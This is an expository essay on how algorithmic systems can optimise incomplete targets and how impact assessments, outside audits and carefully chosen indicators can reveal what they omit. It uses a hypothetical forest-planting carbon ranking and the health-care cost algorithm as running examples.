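The American "80% rule" for employment, a common rule of thumb, would also have misled the hospital. *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) explains that under this rule, each group's acceptance rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those who qualified automatically, so they qualified at about 1.6 times the White rate. Applying the rule would therefore have identified White patients as the disadvantaged group.

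For the forest project, suppose plots scoring 100 tonnes per hectare support grazing for an average of one family in the lowlands and six in the hills. A carbon ranking treats these plots as equal, but the breakdown shows that hill families would bear more of the harm. The company should decide in advance which districts to compare. If it tests 40 districts at the usual 5% significance level, it should expect about two false alarms by chance.

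Asking the people affected can reveal things that are in no dataset. Kusner and Loftus recommend developing predictive algorithms with them, citing Kristian Lum, a statistician who invited people affected by bail decisions to speak at conferences that bail algorithm researchers attend. The team has to seek people out. Users of a social network see its rankings every day and can complain, but a patient who never got a call from a nurse may not know that software had scored her, and a family that gathers plants in a forest may not hear about the planting until the trees arrive.

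The last check is to examine the cases the system ranks highest. Neth imagines a university department that maximises its publication count and floods journals with variations of the same paper. Anyone who read five papers by its most productive member would notice the repetition. The forest company could take an ecologist and people who use the land to its 20 highest-ranked plots, and ask them whether each is a good place for trees. It should include some randomly chosen plots, without telling the visitors which are which, so it can tell whether the top plots are unusual.

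### Incomplete target, bad measurement or poor model

A disappointing result from one of these checks doesn't always mean that the target is incomplete. The training records may be wrong, or the model may predict them badly. Suppose the forest company examines plots where trees have already grown, and its model predicts 100 tonnes of carbon per hectare.

- If the company's records for those plots say 70 tonnes, the model is poor. The company needs more varied training data or a better way of fitting the model.
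- If the records also say 100 but a crew measuring the trunks finds 70, the measurement is bad. The company needs to correct the records and retrain the model on them.
- If the crew finds 100 as well, but families have lost their hunting ground, the target is incomplete. Only a change to the target, or to who makes the decision, will help.

Testing the model first makes sense because the company already has the data. The company should test it separately for each district, since a model that is accurate on average can still perform poorly in one of them.

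By these tests, the health-care algorithm had an incomplete target. Its predictions matched actual costs for both groups, and insurers record costs carefully. The repair is the same even if one considers need the real target and cost a bad measurement of it, because flawless billing records would still leave out untreated illness.

People can waste a lot of work improving a model when the problem is an incomplete target. When the researchers trained their own cost predictor on the hospital's patients, Black patients made up 14.1% of its top group, which was no improvement on the commercial algorithm's 17.7%. As long as hospitals spend less on equally ill Black patients, a more accurate prediction of cost will reproduce that gap.

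A problem with a model's inputs can also be mistaken for an incomplete target. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes a model of stroke risk that relied on colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury. These have little to do with strokes, but people who use a lot of health care have more of them on record. The model could therefore work less well for people who rarely see a doctor. Stroke is a sensible target, so the fix is to change the model's inputs and keep the target.

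### How the checks mislead

A measurement can be taken too early to detect harm. Suppose the company plants trees on grassland and counts ground-nesting birds two years later, when the saplings are still knee-high and the count hasn't changed. Ten years on, the canopy closes and the birds leave. Kusner and Loftus suggest mapping the chain of causes in advance. Their example is a scholarship that lets a single parent work fewer hours and study more, which raises her grades and eventually improves her chances of getting into law school. In the company's case, shade drives the birds away, so the company could forecast canopy cover for each site and ask an ecologist which species would tolerate it, without waiting for the decline.

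Something else may have caused the change. If incomes fall by 20% in villages near the new planting just after a sawmill closes, and by 17% in villages that relied on the same sawmill but had no planting, the planting may explain about 3 percentage points of the drop. This estimate assumes that incomes in both groups would have fallen equally without the planting, so a randomised test gives stronger evidence. Kusner and Loftus warn that several different causal explanations can usually produce the same data, so the company will also need advice from people who know the area.

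The system's own actions can also distort a comparison between its scores and later outcomes. If the care programme had quickly made its patients healthier, comparing their scores with their later health would have made the algorithm look less accurate than it was. Obermeyer and colleagues ran several tests to rule out a large effect of this kind. The forest company has the same problem when it surveys land it has already planted, so where possible it should survey plots before planting them.

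An incomplete target is hardest to detect when it omits an attribute that nobody has measured. The researchers could break down the results by race only because the hospital's records included patients' self-reported race. A forest company may have no record of who gathers medicinal plants, and its breakdown by district would then show no loss of those plants anywhere.

A small survey may miss the gathering entirely. If people gather plants on 26% of all plots and the company visits ten plots at random, it would find no gathering about one time in 20, since 0.74 to the tenth power is roughly 0.05. Asking gatherers where they go would probably find those plots faster.

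### Evidence that justifies an assessment

An impact assessment is a documented process for identifying and measuring how a system affects people and their surroundings. It takes time and money but does not commit anyone to changing the target, so a team can start one on weaker evidence than it would need to adopt a new target.

Requiring proof of harm before assessing a target would be too strict. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 791 measures that computing researchers had proposed for the ethical qualities of AI systems, and found no case in which anyone had traced a measurement of one part of a system to harm that users experienced. Only 26.9% of the measures came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result. Without a criterion, a team can explain away almost any gap after seeing it, so it should write down beforehand how large a gap would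 prompt an assessment.

A gap between groups with equal scores seems to be enough evidence that the target is incomplete if it exceeds that limit and appears again in a second year or sample. So does a pattern among the highest-ranked cases, such as local people rejecting six of the top 20 plots but only one of 20 random ones, for reasons that carbon measurements can't reflect. A general decline across a region is weaker evidence, at least until the company has looked at places where it hasn't planted. If the model fails to predict its own target, the team should usually fix that first and then repeat the checks.

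One person's account can also be enough to justify an investigation if it describes a specific loss and a plausible way for the system to cause it. If a hunter reports that a plot the system recommended for planting is the only place his village can hunt in winter, the company doesn't need a statistical test before it investigates. If the plot contains a burial ground, the company should investigate before planting, because nobody could undo the damage by the time a survey could measure it.

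## Finding what is missing with an impact assessment

After a hunter's complaint or an unexplained gap between districts, the forest company knows of one thing that its carbon target leaves out. There may be others that nobody has complained about yet, and an impact assessment is a systematic way to look for them. IEEE 7010-2020, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), recommends a procedure for assessing how AI and other autonomous systems affect human well-being. Schiff and colleagues, who helped to develop the standard, use it as their model of a good assessment.

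### The steps of IEEE 7010

The first step is an internal analysis, in which the system's developers and managers list who might use it and for what, including users and uses they never had in mind, and the harms that could follow. Schiff and colleagues cite research showing that engineers often focus on the physical harm a single product might do and pay less attention to social, emotional or economic harm.

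The standard's list of well-being domains can help find what is missing. Schiff and colleagues count twelve domains but name eleven: affect (people's moods and feelings), community, culture, education, economy, environment, health, human settlements, government, psychological or mental well-being, and work. The twelfth is probably satisfaction with life, which Havrda and Rakova (2020), in *Enhanced well-being assessment as basis for the practical implementation*, list beside affect as a component of subjective well-being. In the forest project, someone reading the list might see "culture" and ask about burial grounds, or see "work" and ask about jobs in timber.

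The team then talks to the system's users and to people it affects indirectly. It might ask about their health, income, relationships or state of mind. Havrda and Rakova advise also bringing in academics and human rights groups, and going back to everyone regularly. They imagine a company building an AI assistant that suggests games, stories and online content for parents and young children. The company worries that parents will spend less time with their children and that the children will become addicted to screens. Both harms could count as success if the assistant's target were minutes of use. The company consults parents, regulators, local government, nurseries, kindergartens and civil society groups in the pilot city.

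Next, the team chooses at least one indicator for each impact and collects data on it. In an example from Schiff and colleagues, a developer identifies the environment as a concern and air pollution as the specific impact, then uses an established measure to see whether pollution has risen or fallen. The data can come from surveys, focus groups, public statistics or the system's own output. Much of it will be data the developer didn't need to build the system.

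Finally, the team analyses the results, decides what to change and starts again. Nobody can complete an assessment during design, because some effects appear only when people use the system. Schiff and colleagues therefore exclude many tools called impact assessments. Some cover only a few kinds of impact, and others have developers anticipate likely harms and follow best practice without measuring anything.

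| Step | What the team does | What it should have in writing afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Internal analysis | Lists users, uses and possible effects, domain by domain | A first list of impacts and of the people they may fall on |
| Engagement | Asks those people what they expect or have experienced | A corrected list, showing who raised each concern |
| Data collection | Chooses indicators, then measures them before and after release | A dashboard of indicators, a data plan and the measurements |
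| Repetition | Analyses the data, changes the system and reviews the list | A record of findings, decisions and concerns still without an indicator |

Havrda and Rakova mention the dashboard and the data planning. A team would need the other documents in the table to get from one step to the next. The last of these is easy to neglect, but without it a later team cannot tell whether an earlier team measured a concern and found no harm, or never measured it.

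### Assessing the forest project

In Schiff and colleagues' hypothetical case, the company uses internal analysis to identify possible effects on biodiversity, the local economy and the well-being of native groups. It can therefore find several of its omitted attributes before consulting anyone outside. But it can't learn this way which valley the hunting ground is in, or how much losing it would matter.

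The company then explains to the local governments buying its system why they should consider more than carbon. It also asks for the views of conservation groups, landowners, scientists, officials, local businesses and native people. Schiff and colleagues suggest participatory action research, in which the people concerned help carry out the research as well as answer its questions. Consultation may also produce data, because each group tends to have different information that the company needs. The forestry office might have harvest permits, a clinic might have disease records, and hunters might know where the deer spend the winter.

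At the start, the company may have been optimising forest area as a share of all land, or SDG indicator 15.3.1, the share of land that is degraded. As concerns emerge, it adds others, and Schiff and colleagues give three examples from the SDGs:

- Disease: the number of people who need treatment or other help against neglected tropical diseases (3.3.5).
- Disaster loss: direct economic losses from disasters, relative to gross domestic product (1.5.2).
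- Public participation: the share of cities where civil society has a direct, regular and democratic part in urban planning (11.3.2).

The company and its partners would try to measure these alongside carbon and forest area.

The examples show how far an assessment can move from its starting point, but none of the three covers the company's original concerns about species, local livelihoods and native land use. A figure about city planning may be a poor measure of who has a say over a forest. Schiff and colleagues do say that the indicators needn't come from the SDGs. A company running a real assessment should go through its list of concerns one at a time and check that each has an indicator or a written reason for having none. Otherwise it could add indicators and still leave out the hunting ground.

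Consultation can also produce conflicting demands. A sawmill owner may want fast-growing timber on the same hillside where a conservation group wants native woodland. Schiff and colleagues hope that engagement will build consensus, and sometimes it may, for example if the sawmill owner would accept a different hillside. Where it doesn't, the assessment will have made the conflict visible, but someone will still have to decide how to resolve it.

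As of 2020, Schiff and colleagues knew of no restoration project that had assessed its AI system in this way.

### Six criteria, and the weakest of them

Schiff and colleagues propose six criteria for judging a procedure of this kind.

- Broad: it covers many kinds of social, economic and environmental effect, so that narrower tools, such as tests for bias, can fit inside it.
- Operationalizable: it leads from a principle to specific actions at a specific stage, and makes someone responsible who has the power to carry them out.
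- Flexible: people can adapt it to different systems and settings. ALGO-CARE, an assessment for algorithms in criminal justice, includes the question of whether officers keep their discretion.
- Iterative: the team repeats it as the system or its surroundings change.
- Guided: someone of moderate skill can follow the instructions, and there is public evidence that the procedure works.
- Participatory: people from several disciplines contribute, and so do those whom the system may affect.

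They consider guidance the most challenging of these at present. Developers have no table that matches each impact to a repair, and they doubt that anyone could write a complete one. If an assessment shows that tropical disease has increased in villages near the new planting, the company could add disease to the scoring formula, keep trees a certain distance from houses, pay for a clinic or stop planting there. It must choose among these remedies largely on its own judgement.

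This weakness seems to follow from the breadth and flexibility, because instructions that cover both a chatbot and a forest can't be very specific about either. Schiff and colleagues suggest writing separate guidance for particular sectors and types of system, with help from the groups concerned.

Companies also have trouble telling whether a remedy has worked. Altiorem's *AI governance behind the scenes*, a library summary of a report that drew on more than 60 companies, lists this and gathering information among the main difficulties with AI impact assessments.

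It may also be unclear who should act on the findings. Engineers may see their job as making a sound product, and managers may see theirs as earning revenue. Companies often expect social scientists and ethicists to deal with everything else, but give them only an advisory role. Schiff and colleagues warn that reviewers who don't understand a system may ban one that engineers could have modified, or approve one without grasping its risks. They recommend putting technical and non-technical staff on the same team. In the forest company, the person who interviews the hunters would work with the engineers who write the scoring formula. If she reports to a separate community relations office, the engineers may never hear about the hunting ground.

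### An audit by outsiders

A developer runs an IEEE 7010 assessment on its own system. In *Impact Matters!*, Züger, State and Winter (2026) propose the Impact-AI-method for outsiders to use. They developed it over about eight months at the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin, with Greenpeace and Economy for the Common Good, an organisation that assesses companies' contributions to the public interest. They designed it mainly for projects that claim to serve society or the environment, which would include the forest project.

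To prepare, the auditors talk to the project's owners, read what is public, and request funding details, earlier audits and technical documents. They also interview independent experts in the field, then adapt their questions to the project.

The auditors then hold at least four interviews, for which the standard guides contain 218 questions. An organisational lead answers questions about how people run the project and about its social, environmental and economic effects. A technical lead explains how the AI system works and answers questions about the system's own effects, such as its energy use. If needed, the auditors also interview users or people the system affects.

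Afterwards, the auditors analyse the transcripts and documents and rate the project against 32 criteria on a five-point scale from red to green. The method has since changed, and HIIG's *Impact AI* page now describes seven steps and 25 criteria.

The auditors' questions about the project's goal, intended outcomes, concrete outputs and theory of change are especially relevant to an incomplete target. A theory of change explains how the outputs should bring about the outcomes. The forest system's output is a ranked list of plots, and the outcome its makers want is a healthy forest that stores carbon for decades. Explaining how one leads to the other would force the company to state its assumptions, including that nobody will cut the trees down. The auditors also consider whether AI is needed at all or whether, as Züger puts it in Döbereiner's interview *The image of AI as a tool is far too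 simple* (2026), there is a much simpler way to solve the problem.

The first trials were on AI for democracy. To find candidates, the team compiled a dataset of 98 AI projects that claim to serve democratic purposes (described by Youssef and Züger in *Can AI strengthen democracy?*). By the spring of 2026 the team had audited two projects by established non-governmental organisations, one against disinformation and one on how citizens form opinions. The first of HIIG's three case studies so far covers Full Fact AI, software from the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact. The software monitors the media and picks out claims that may be worth checking, and people then judge whether the claims are true.

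The main lesson Züger and colleagues drew from the first two audits was that even projects with similar aims needed some questions of their own, mostly about possible harms, side effects and technical details. The other questions and the criteria stayed the same, so the researchers consider the results comparable. Their report on Full Fact AI sets out strengths, possible improvements and recommendations. The researchers say they hope to bring about concrete change inside projects, but a recommendation does not show that a change has been made. They plan 15 audits in all.

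The forest company would benefit from auditors whose income doesn't depend on its carbon score. But in this method, interviews with the people a system affects are optional, and the four core interviews are with the project's own staff. If neither lead knows about the hunting ground, the auditors could finish those interviews without learning about it. The method is also meant only for systems already in use, and by then the company may have planted the trees. An IEEE 7010 assessment can start earlier, so a company could run one during design and invite outside auditors after the first season.

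HIIG's conditions probably also affect which systems it audits. Owners have to agree to take part, and a company with something to hide is unlikely to volunteer.

### What rules and standards ask for

The European Union's AI Act will require some organisations that use high-risk AI systems to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment and notify a market surveillance authority of the result. The digital omnibus, a package of amendments adopted in 2026, postponed this duty. *AI Impact Assessment Template*, a guide by the software vendor Aona AI, gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI inside certain regulated products.

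ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard published in 2025, gives guidance on what an AI impact assessment should cover, including the system's purpose, intended uses, possible misuse and effects on people. Züger and colleagues point out that the standard doesn't supply concrete questions, so an organisation has to write its own.

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is for government agencies and their suppliers. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2021) describes it as an electronic questionnaire whose numerical score puts a system into a risk tier. It includes questions about whether the stakes are very high, whether the effects are reversible and whether someone is accountable for the system. Canadian critics called it shallow because it didn't require an agency to explain how the system works or which metrics its makers used.

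These are duties or advice to assess, record and report. As described here, none of them requires an organisation to change what its system optimises. An agency could fill in the Canadian questionnaire accurately, learn that its system belongs in a high tier, accept closer oversight and keep the same target.

The Government of the Netherlands' *AI Impact assessment 2.0* (2023) comes closer to addressing the target. In the first of its two parts, an organisation sets out the system's purpose and expected effects, then uses these answers to assess whether to use AI and what measures to take. The second part covers design, implementation and use. Writing down the system's purpose gives a team at least a chance to compare it with the scoring formula.

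### Impacts as stand-ins for harm

Metcalf and colleagues accept that impact assessments can be useful but argue that people misunderstand what the assessments measure. A harm is what happens to someone in that person's own circumstances, while an impact is a standard measure that assessors can compare across cases and officials can act on. An assessed impact is therefore itself a proxy for harm and may differ widely from it.

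Metcalf and colleagues draw a comparison with environmental assessments, which have a longer history. To assess a factory's effect on a river, specialists estimate how much pollutant the water will contain and how much it would have contained without the factory. They use these estimates as proxies for harms they don't measure directly, such as illness, spoiled crops and a riverbank where nobody wants to sit any more. Such proxies can fail badly. Metcalf and colleagues cite exposure to lead at levels that regulators once permitted, which later research linked to cognitive and behavioural effects in children.

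They also invoke Goodhart's law to warn that an organisation that works only on its measured impacts may leave the harms unchanged. They argue that the people who suffer most are the least likely to appear in the measurements, because they have the least power over how others conduct the assessment. If the assessors present their work as comprehensive, harms they didn't measure may become even harder to raise.

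In the forest project, an impact assessment could therefore replace one incomplete target with another. "Hectares of hunting ground lost" is an impact, while the harm is that a family has no meat in February. The impact may not be a good measure of the harm, because losing five hectares might make no difference in one village and end winter hunting in another. The SDG indicators in Schiff and colleagues' example are even further from the harm, because they describe whole countries or their cities.

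One reply is that any assessment that measures something uses proxies, and that without measurement the company would have only its carbon score. Metcalf and colleagues don't propose giving up measurement. They want assessors to keep impacts as close as possible to harms, and to combine kinds of expertise to trace the connection between the two. With a toxin, a chemist knows how it moves through groundwater, a doctor knows what it does to the body, and a psychologist knows how exposed children learn. IEEE 7010 goes part of the way by having developers ask people about their lives and revisit the indicators. How well that works depends on whether the indicators still reflect the family's account of February once someone has turned it into a number.

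### Who can demand a change

The other part of the criticism is about power. Metcalf and colleagues argue that an assessment makes an organisation accountable only if the organisation submits it to a forum, a body that can judge it and require changes or provide a remedy. In the United States, a developer planning a pipeline has to satisfy agencies that can demand changes to the plan on environmental grounds. A company that commissions a human rights assessment of itself usually has no such body to satisfy, so it decides which findings to act on. Over time, such companies may come to define for themselves what counts as an adequate assessment.

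Making assessments compulsory doesn't necessarily solve this. A bill proposed in the US Congress in 2019 would have required large companies using certain kinds of data to assess their algorithms, but would have let them decide whether to publish the results.

The main example is Facebook's 2018 assessment of its effect on human rights in Myanmar, which it carried out with the consulting firm Business for Social Responsibility. Critics had accused the company of playing a key part in a conflict that forced 650,000 Rohingya people to flee to Bangladesh. The consultants found actual impacts on rights such as security, privacy and freedom of expression. One was that Facebook might fail to identify and remove accounts that people were using to incite violence. According to Metcalf and colleagues, the report didn't mention the refugee crisis and came after the events, too late to prevent them.

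Facebook did remove pages and accounts connected with the Myanmar military, including those of its commander-in-chief. Metcalf and colleagues attribute the removals to both public pressure and the assessment, but their effects are hard to separate because the pressure also helped bring about the assessment. Removing accounts also doesn't change what a ranking system optimises.

Companies usually circulate voluntary assessments only internally, so the public can't react to them. Facebook's was unusual in being published. Voluntary assessments might be defended on the grounds that the public can be the forum, since boycotts and bad publicity cost a company money, but that defense fails when the public never sees the assessment. Metcalf and colleagues do allow that self-study is better than no study.

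The evidence that scrutiny changes systems is better when the scrutiny is external and public. In the Gender Shades project, Joy Buolamwini and others tested facial recognition products from large technology companies. The products were less accurate for people with darker skin and least accurate for darker-skinned women. A year later, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini compared these products with others that Gender Shades had not audited. The audited products were significantly less biased, which suggests that being named had pushed their makers to improve them.

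However, Gender Shades audited one kind of error and was not an impact assessment. The researchers had no formal relationship with the companies and already knew which gap to look for. The companies could also respond by making their products more accurate, without giving up anything their target rewarded. A company that stops maximising carbon on its best plots gives up part of its original goal, so bad publicity may be less likely to change its behaviour. The health-care study is a closer parallel because the maker tested a new label after researchers showed what the old one left out, but that study also came from outside the company. Neither case shows a company changing an objective because of its own impact assessment, which would be more relevant evidence.

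The local governments that buy the system could serve as a forum for the forest project. In 2018 AI Now, a research institute, proposed that public agencies use their purchasing rules to make suppliers open their systems to public scrutiny. A local government's contract could bar the company from planting in a district until the government has reviewed the assessment, and allow hunters, farmers and conservation groups to object before the government decides. The contract should also specify whether a successful objection means the company must drop the plot, change the formula for every plot, or submit a new plan.

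## Turning a concern into something measurable

After its consultation, the forest company has a list of concerns in people's own words. Hunters fear a winter without meat, a nurse expects more tropical disease, farmers downstream worry about floods, and several people complain that nobody asked them. To track any of these concerns, the company needs an indicator, and most of them could be measured by several different indicators.

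Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025), in *Measuring the right thing*, argue that the company should choose its indicators rather than measure everything anyone suggests and publish all the results. They discuss a bank whose algorithm decides who gets a loan. The bank could report how often men and women get loans, how often each group gets loans it can't repay, and many other measures of fairness. But to decide whether the algorithm was acceptable, readers would still need to know which figures mattered most. Mathematicians have also proved that a system can almost never do well on all of these measures at once. In simulations the paper cites, equalising approval rates gave a disadvantaged group many loans its members couldn't repay, and the harm from the defaults often outweighed the benefit of the extra loans.

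Indicators chosen without stated reasons can mislead. A company that greenwashes, for example, publishes only the environmental figures that flatter it. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp therefore want anyone who chooses a metric, their word for an indicator, to justify the choice in two steps.

### From a concept to one reading of it

A concept such as fairness or safety is too general to measure, so the first step is to choose one definite reading of it, which philosophers call a conception. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp would choose the reading that best serves the concept's purpose in the given setting. By purpose they mean the one it ought to serve, so if a society uses "justice" mainly to punish a marginalised group, nobody should base a measure on that use.

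Car insurance spreads costs among the people insured, and whether it does so fairly depends on what fairness means. On one reading, everyone shares all the risks equally. On another, people share costs only with those who face similar risks. Suppose young drivers cost an insurer £500 a year on average and older drivers £300, and there are equally many of each. Under the first reading, everyone should pay £400. Under the second, young drivers should pay £500 and older drivers £300. Equal premiums therefore indicate fairness on the first reading and unfairness on the second. Countries often apply the first reading to health insurance, while most car insurance follows the second.

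The hunters' concern can also be read in several ways. It could be about land (the area where people may hunt), food (whether families get enough game in winter) or custom (whether parents can teach their children to hunt where their grandparents did). The company is tracking hunting to avoid plans that take away something people need and can't replace. If families in this valley have no other meat in winter, the food reading fits best. In a valley where families buy their meat but hold ceremonies on the hunting ground, a food survey would show no harm even if the company planted trees over the whole ground.

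Sometimes a concern contains two concepts and needs splitting. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp give the example of an employer who fills jobs by lottery. Everyone has an equal chance, but the procedure seems unfair because it ignores merit, so the fairness of the outcome and the fairness of the procedure need separate measures. They would split a concept only where the division follows a real difference in the world. The hunters' complaint contains such a difference, because the company could consult every hunter and then plant on their land anyway, or leave the land alone without speaking to anyone. "We will have no meat" and "nobody asked us" therefore need different indicators.

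### From the reading to an indicator

The second step is to break the chosen reading into things someone can measure and justify each one for the setting. If the company combines them into one figure, it also has to justify the weights. In the bank example, Buijsman and Veluwenkamp start from the philosopher John Rawls's view that inequalities are acceptable only if they benefit the worst-off. The bank should then use the measure that best tracks the finances of the worst-off group. Loans that borrowers can't repay do them the most damage, so the bank should compare how often each group gets such loans. In medical diagnosis, the most harmful error may be a missed illness, in which case the same reading would lead to a different measure.

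For winter food, the company could measure how many families get game, how often they get it, or how much they get. People probably remember whether they ate venison last week better than how many kilograms they ate. A reasonable indicator is therefore the percentage of hunting households that say, in late February, that they ate locally hunted game in at least three of the last four weeks. The company should finalize its list of hunting households before planting begins. Otherwise families who give up hunting will drop off the list, and the percentage may rise because they are no longer counted.

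This procedure produces reasons that other people can examine, but it doesn't guarantee that the reasons are good. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp acknowledge that the paper their bank example draws on defends its choice of Rawls only by pointing to his influence. They expect choosing between readings to remain difficult, and suggest that assessors at least state which reading they chose and why.

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that many disputes about formulas are really disputes about values, and that putting them in mathematical terms makes it harder for the people affected to take part. The company should therefore agree with the hunters, in ordinary language, on how to interpret the concern before an engineer writes a formula.

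### Validity and reliability

Validity is how well an indicator measures the thing it is named after. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven kinds, drawing on political science, education and psychology. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) uses their list to examine language models that grade text. The table applies the list to the winter game indicator.

| Kind of validity | Question to answer | Winter game indicator |
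|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the figures look plausible? | In an ordinary winter, a village of keen hunters should not score 5% |
| Content | Does it cover everything relevant, and only that? | It omits how much game each household eats |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other sound measures of the same thing? | Villages with high scores should bring home more deer |
| Discriminant | Does it partly measure something else? | If families buy local game, the score may reflect their income |
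| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that it doesn't include? | Families with little game should spend more on shop food |
| Hypothesis | Does it support what people already know about the subject? | Scores should fall in winters when deer are scarce |
| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | The company may spare the winter ground and plant on the summer ground |

Jacobs and Wallach stress that validity is a matter of degree. An indicator can do well on some of these questions and badly on others, and the company has to judge whether it is good enough for the decision at hand.

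Agreement with other measures is reassuring only if those measures are sound. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending. Its scores would probably agree with those of other programs that rely on arrests, but all of them would miss crimes that led to no arrest and count false arrests as crimes. To check the game survey, the company should therefore count deer carcasses rather than run a second survey that relies on the same people's memories.

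A measure that seems sensible can still have serious consequences. Many American school districts rated teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores, and used the ratings to decide who kept their jobs. This encouraged teachers to teach to the test. One of these systems also gave consistently lower ratings to teachers at schools with more poor pupils, pupils learning English and pupils in special education.

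Reliability means that an indicator gives about the same result when the thing it measures hasn't changed. Jacobs and Wallach describe Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with over 26 years' experience, who scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is unlikely to have changed that much. Britain's Universal Credit benefit had a similar problem because it counted the wages that reached a claimant's account during a month-long window. Someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and so lose benefits.

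The game survey could have a similar problem if a village holds a large communal hunt in late January, because a question about the last four weeks would cover the hunt on some interview dates but not on others. The company can test this by interviewing some households again a week later. If the answers differ a lot, it should ask about the whole winter instead. It should also consider whether a real change between interviews, such as in the weather, could explain the difference.

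### Response, timeliness and cost

Even a valid and reliable indicator is of little use if the system's actions can't change it noticeably. The company can check this by estimating the largest effect its planting could plausibly have and comparing that with how much the indicator normally varies. Suppose the game score usually varies by 5 percentage points between winters. If losing the valley would lower the score by 30 points, the loss should be detectable in the survey, but if the drop would be only 2 points, the company needs a different indicator.

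As with village incomes, the company should compare any change with the change in similar villages that have no planting nearby. *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) describes the same need in development impact bonds, which tie investors' returns to the results of a social project. The people running the project must show convincingly that it caused the improvement.

The results must also arrive in time to affect a decision. If the company chooses plots every spring, figures from late February can influence the next planting, but figures published every five years can influence only one planting in five. Where the harm takes years to appear, the company can also track an early sign of it. For flooding, this might be how high the river rises after a day of heavy rain, which hydrologists can measure before a flood destroys homes.

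Manheim recommends matching the effort spent on an indicator to how important it is, how much its use could affect people and how likely someone is to manipulate it. Existing records are worth checking first because they are easy to get, but easily available data can lead people to measure the wrong thing. The h-index, a score for scientists based on citations to their papers, spread partly because anyone could look it up in a database. Universities now use it in hiring and promotion, although it gives little credit for producing datasets or software. Diet surveys are also easy to run, but people's answers are often inaccurate, which is another reason for the company to check its game survey against carcasses.

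### Resistance to gaming

Manheim suggests "pre-gaming" a metric, which means imagining how someone could cheat on it before adopting it. The company's staff could raise the game score by interviewing only families who live far from the planting, or by handing out venison in February. Hunters who oppose the project could say they ate less game than they did. The remedies here are fairly simple. An outside interviewer can visit every household on the list on an unannounced date and count only game that local people hunted.

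Manheim also describes more general defences, each with a cost.

- Keeping the indicator secret prevents people from aiming at it, but it reduces trust, and the secret tends to leak with repeated use.
- Choosing the indicator or its weights after the event also makes cheating harder, but it lets whoever chooses favour one side.
- Setting the weights at random makes gaming less rewarding. It can also seem unfair, and random weights are less likely to match what matters.
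- Human judgement can cover things that numbers miss, though people may then try to flatter the judges.
- Rewarding people for reaching a fixed standard, instead of for the highest possible score, reduces the pressure to cheat but also the reason to do any better.

For the forest project, a secret date seems acceptable, but a secret indicator doesn't, because the hunters need to know what the company is measuring to object to it. Fixed limits also need care. Manheim cites airlines, which had to log their crews' working hours once regulators capped them. The airlines then tried to schedule staff as close to the cap as possible. Similarly, if the company promises to stop planting when the game score has fallen by 15 points, its managers may treat a fall of 14 as permitted.

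### The three SDG indicators

All three SDG indicators that Schiff and colleagues suggested for the forest project fail the tests above, mainly because one project is too small to affect them.

Under the UN's definition of indicator 1.5.2, countries add up direct disaster losses to farming, other productive assets, housing, critical infrastructure and cultural heritage, then divide the total by global gross domestic product (GDP). Suppose the new trees prevent $10 million of flood damage. World GDP is more than $110 trillion, so the indicator falls by about 0.00001 percentage points. If the world economy grew by 3%, the indicator would fall by about 3% even if the damage stayed the same.

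Dividing by national GDP instead would help only a little. In a country with a GDP of $50 billion, $10 million is 0.02%, but one hurricane could cause losses hundreds of times larger. The UN's disaster office warns that large catastrophes greatly influence the data and that most international sources leave out events below some threshold. The indicator also omits indirect losses, such as the income a farmer loses while a flooded road is closed.

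The Government of Bangladesh's *Indicator 3.3.5* page, on neglected tropical diseases, lists 49,873,889 people in need of treatment for 2016 and 56,339,392 for 2019, a rise of about 13%. If a planting project there had caused 500 more people to need treatment, it would have added less than 0.001% to the 2019 figure. The indicator may also omit the disease that worries people. The SDGs list malaria separately from the neglected tropical diseases, so a malaria outbreak near the new trees wouldn't affect 3.3.5.

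Indicator 11.3.2 measures the share of cities with civic participation in urban planning, so it would stay the same whether the forest company consulted every village or none.

The company can replace each of these with a local indicator. UNEP's *SDG Indicator 1.5.2* page lists disaster losses in dollars and farm losses as separate series, so the company can keep the official damage categories without dividing by GDP. For disease, the table uses leishmaniasis, a neglected tropical disease spread by sandflies, but the right choice depends on the region.

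| Concern | Local indicator | Source and schedule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | New laboratory-confirmed cases of leishmaniasis per 1,000 residents, in villages within 3 km of the planting and in similar villages farther away | Clinic registers every month, and tests in a sample of homes every year | A new clinic would raise the number of recorded cases |
| Flood damage | Dollars of direct damage to homes and crops in each flood, in valleys below the planting and in similar valleys without it | A district survey within a month of each flood, with the rainfall and the river's height | An expensive house counts for more than a poor family's whole crop |
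| A say in decisions | Percentage of land users who knew about the planting plan in time to object and knew how to do so | Outside interviewers, before each planting season | People may know how to object and still have no influence |

The disease indicator has a weakness similar to the health-care algorithm's, since clinics record only the illnesses of people who come in. Testing people in a sample of homes costs more but also finds cases among those who never visit a clinic.

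For the last indicator, the company might prefer to count the objections that led it to drop a plot. Pre-gaming shows that the company could inflate this count by proposing a few plots it never intended to plant, then withdrawing them when people objected. Land users' answers about whether they knew in time to object are harder to fake, and a written list of objections and decisions would let outsiders judge whether anyone had real influence.

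National statistics are still useful as background. If leishmaniasis is rising across the country, the company should be slower to blame its trees for a rise in nearby villages.

### How many indicators to keep

A short list of indicators can leave out something important. Manheim points out that if reading and arithmetic each make up half of a school's score, science, art and physical education don't count at all. Even a crude measure, such as hours of art lessons, would reduce the pressure to cancel those lessons. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp also think it is a mistake to expect one metric to capture a whole concept, because a concept may have several parts, each with several aspects to measure.

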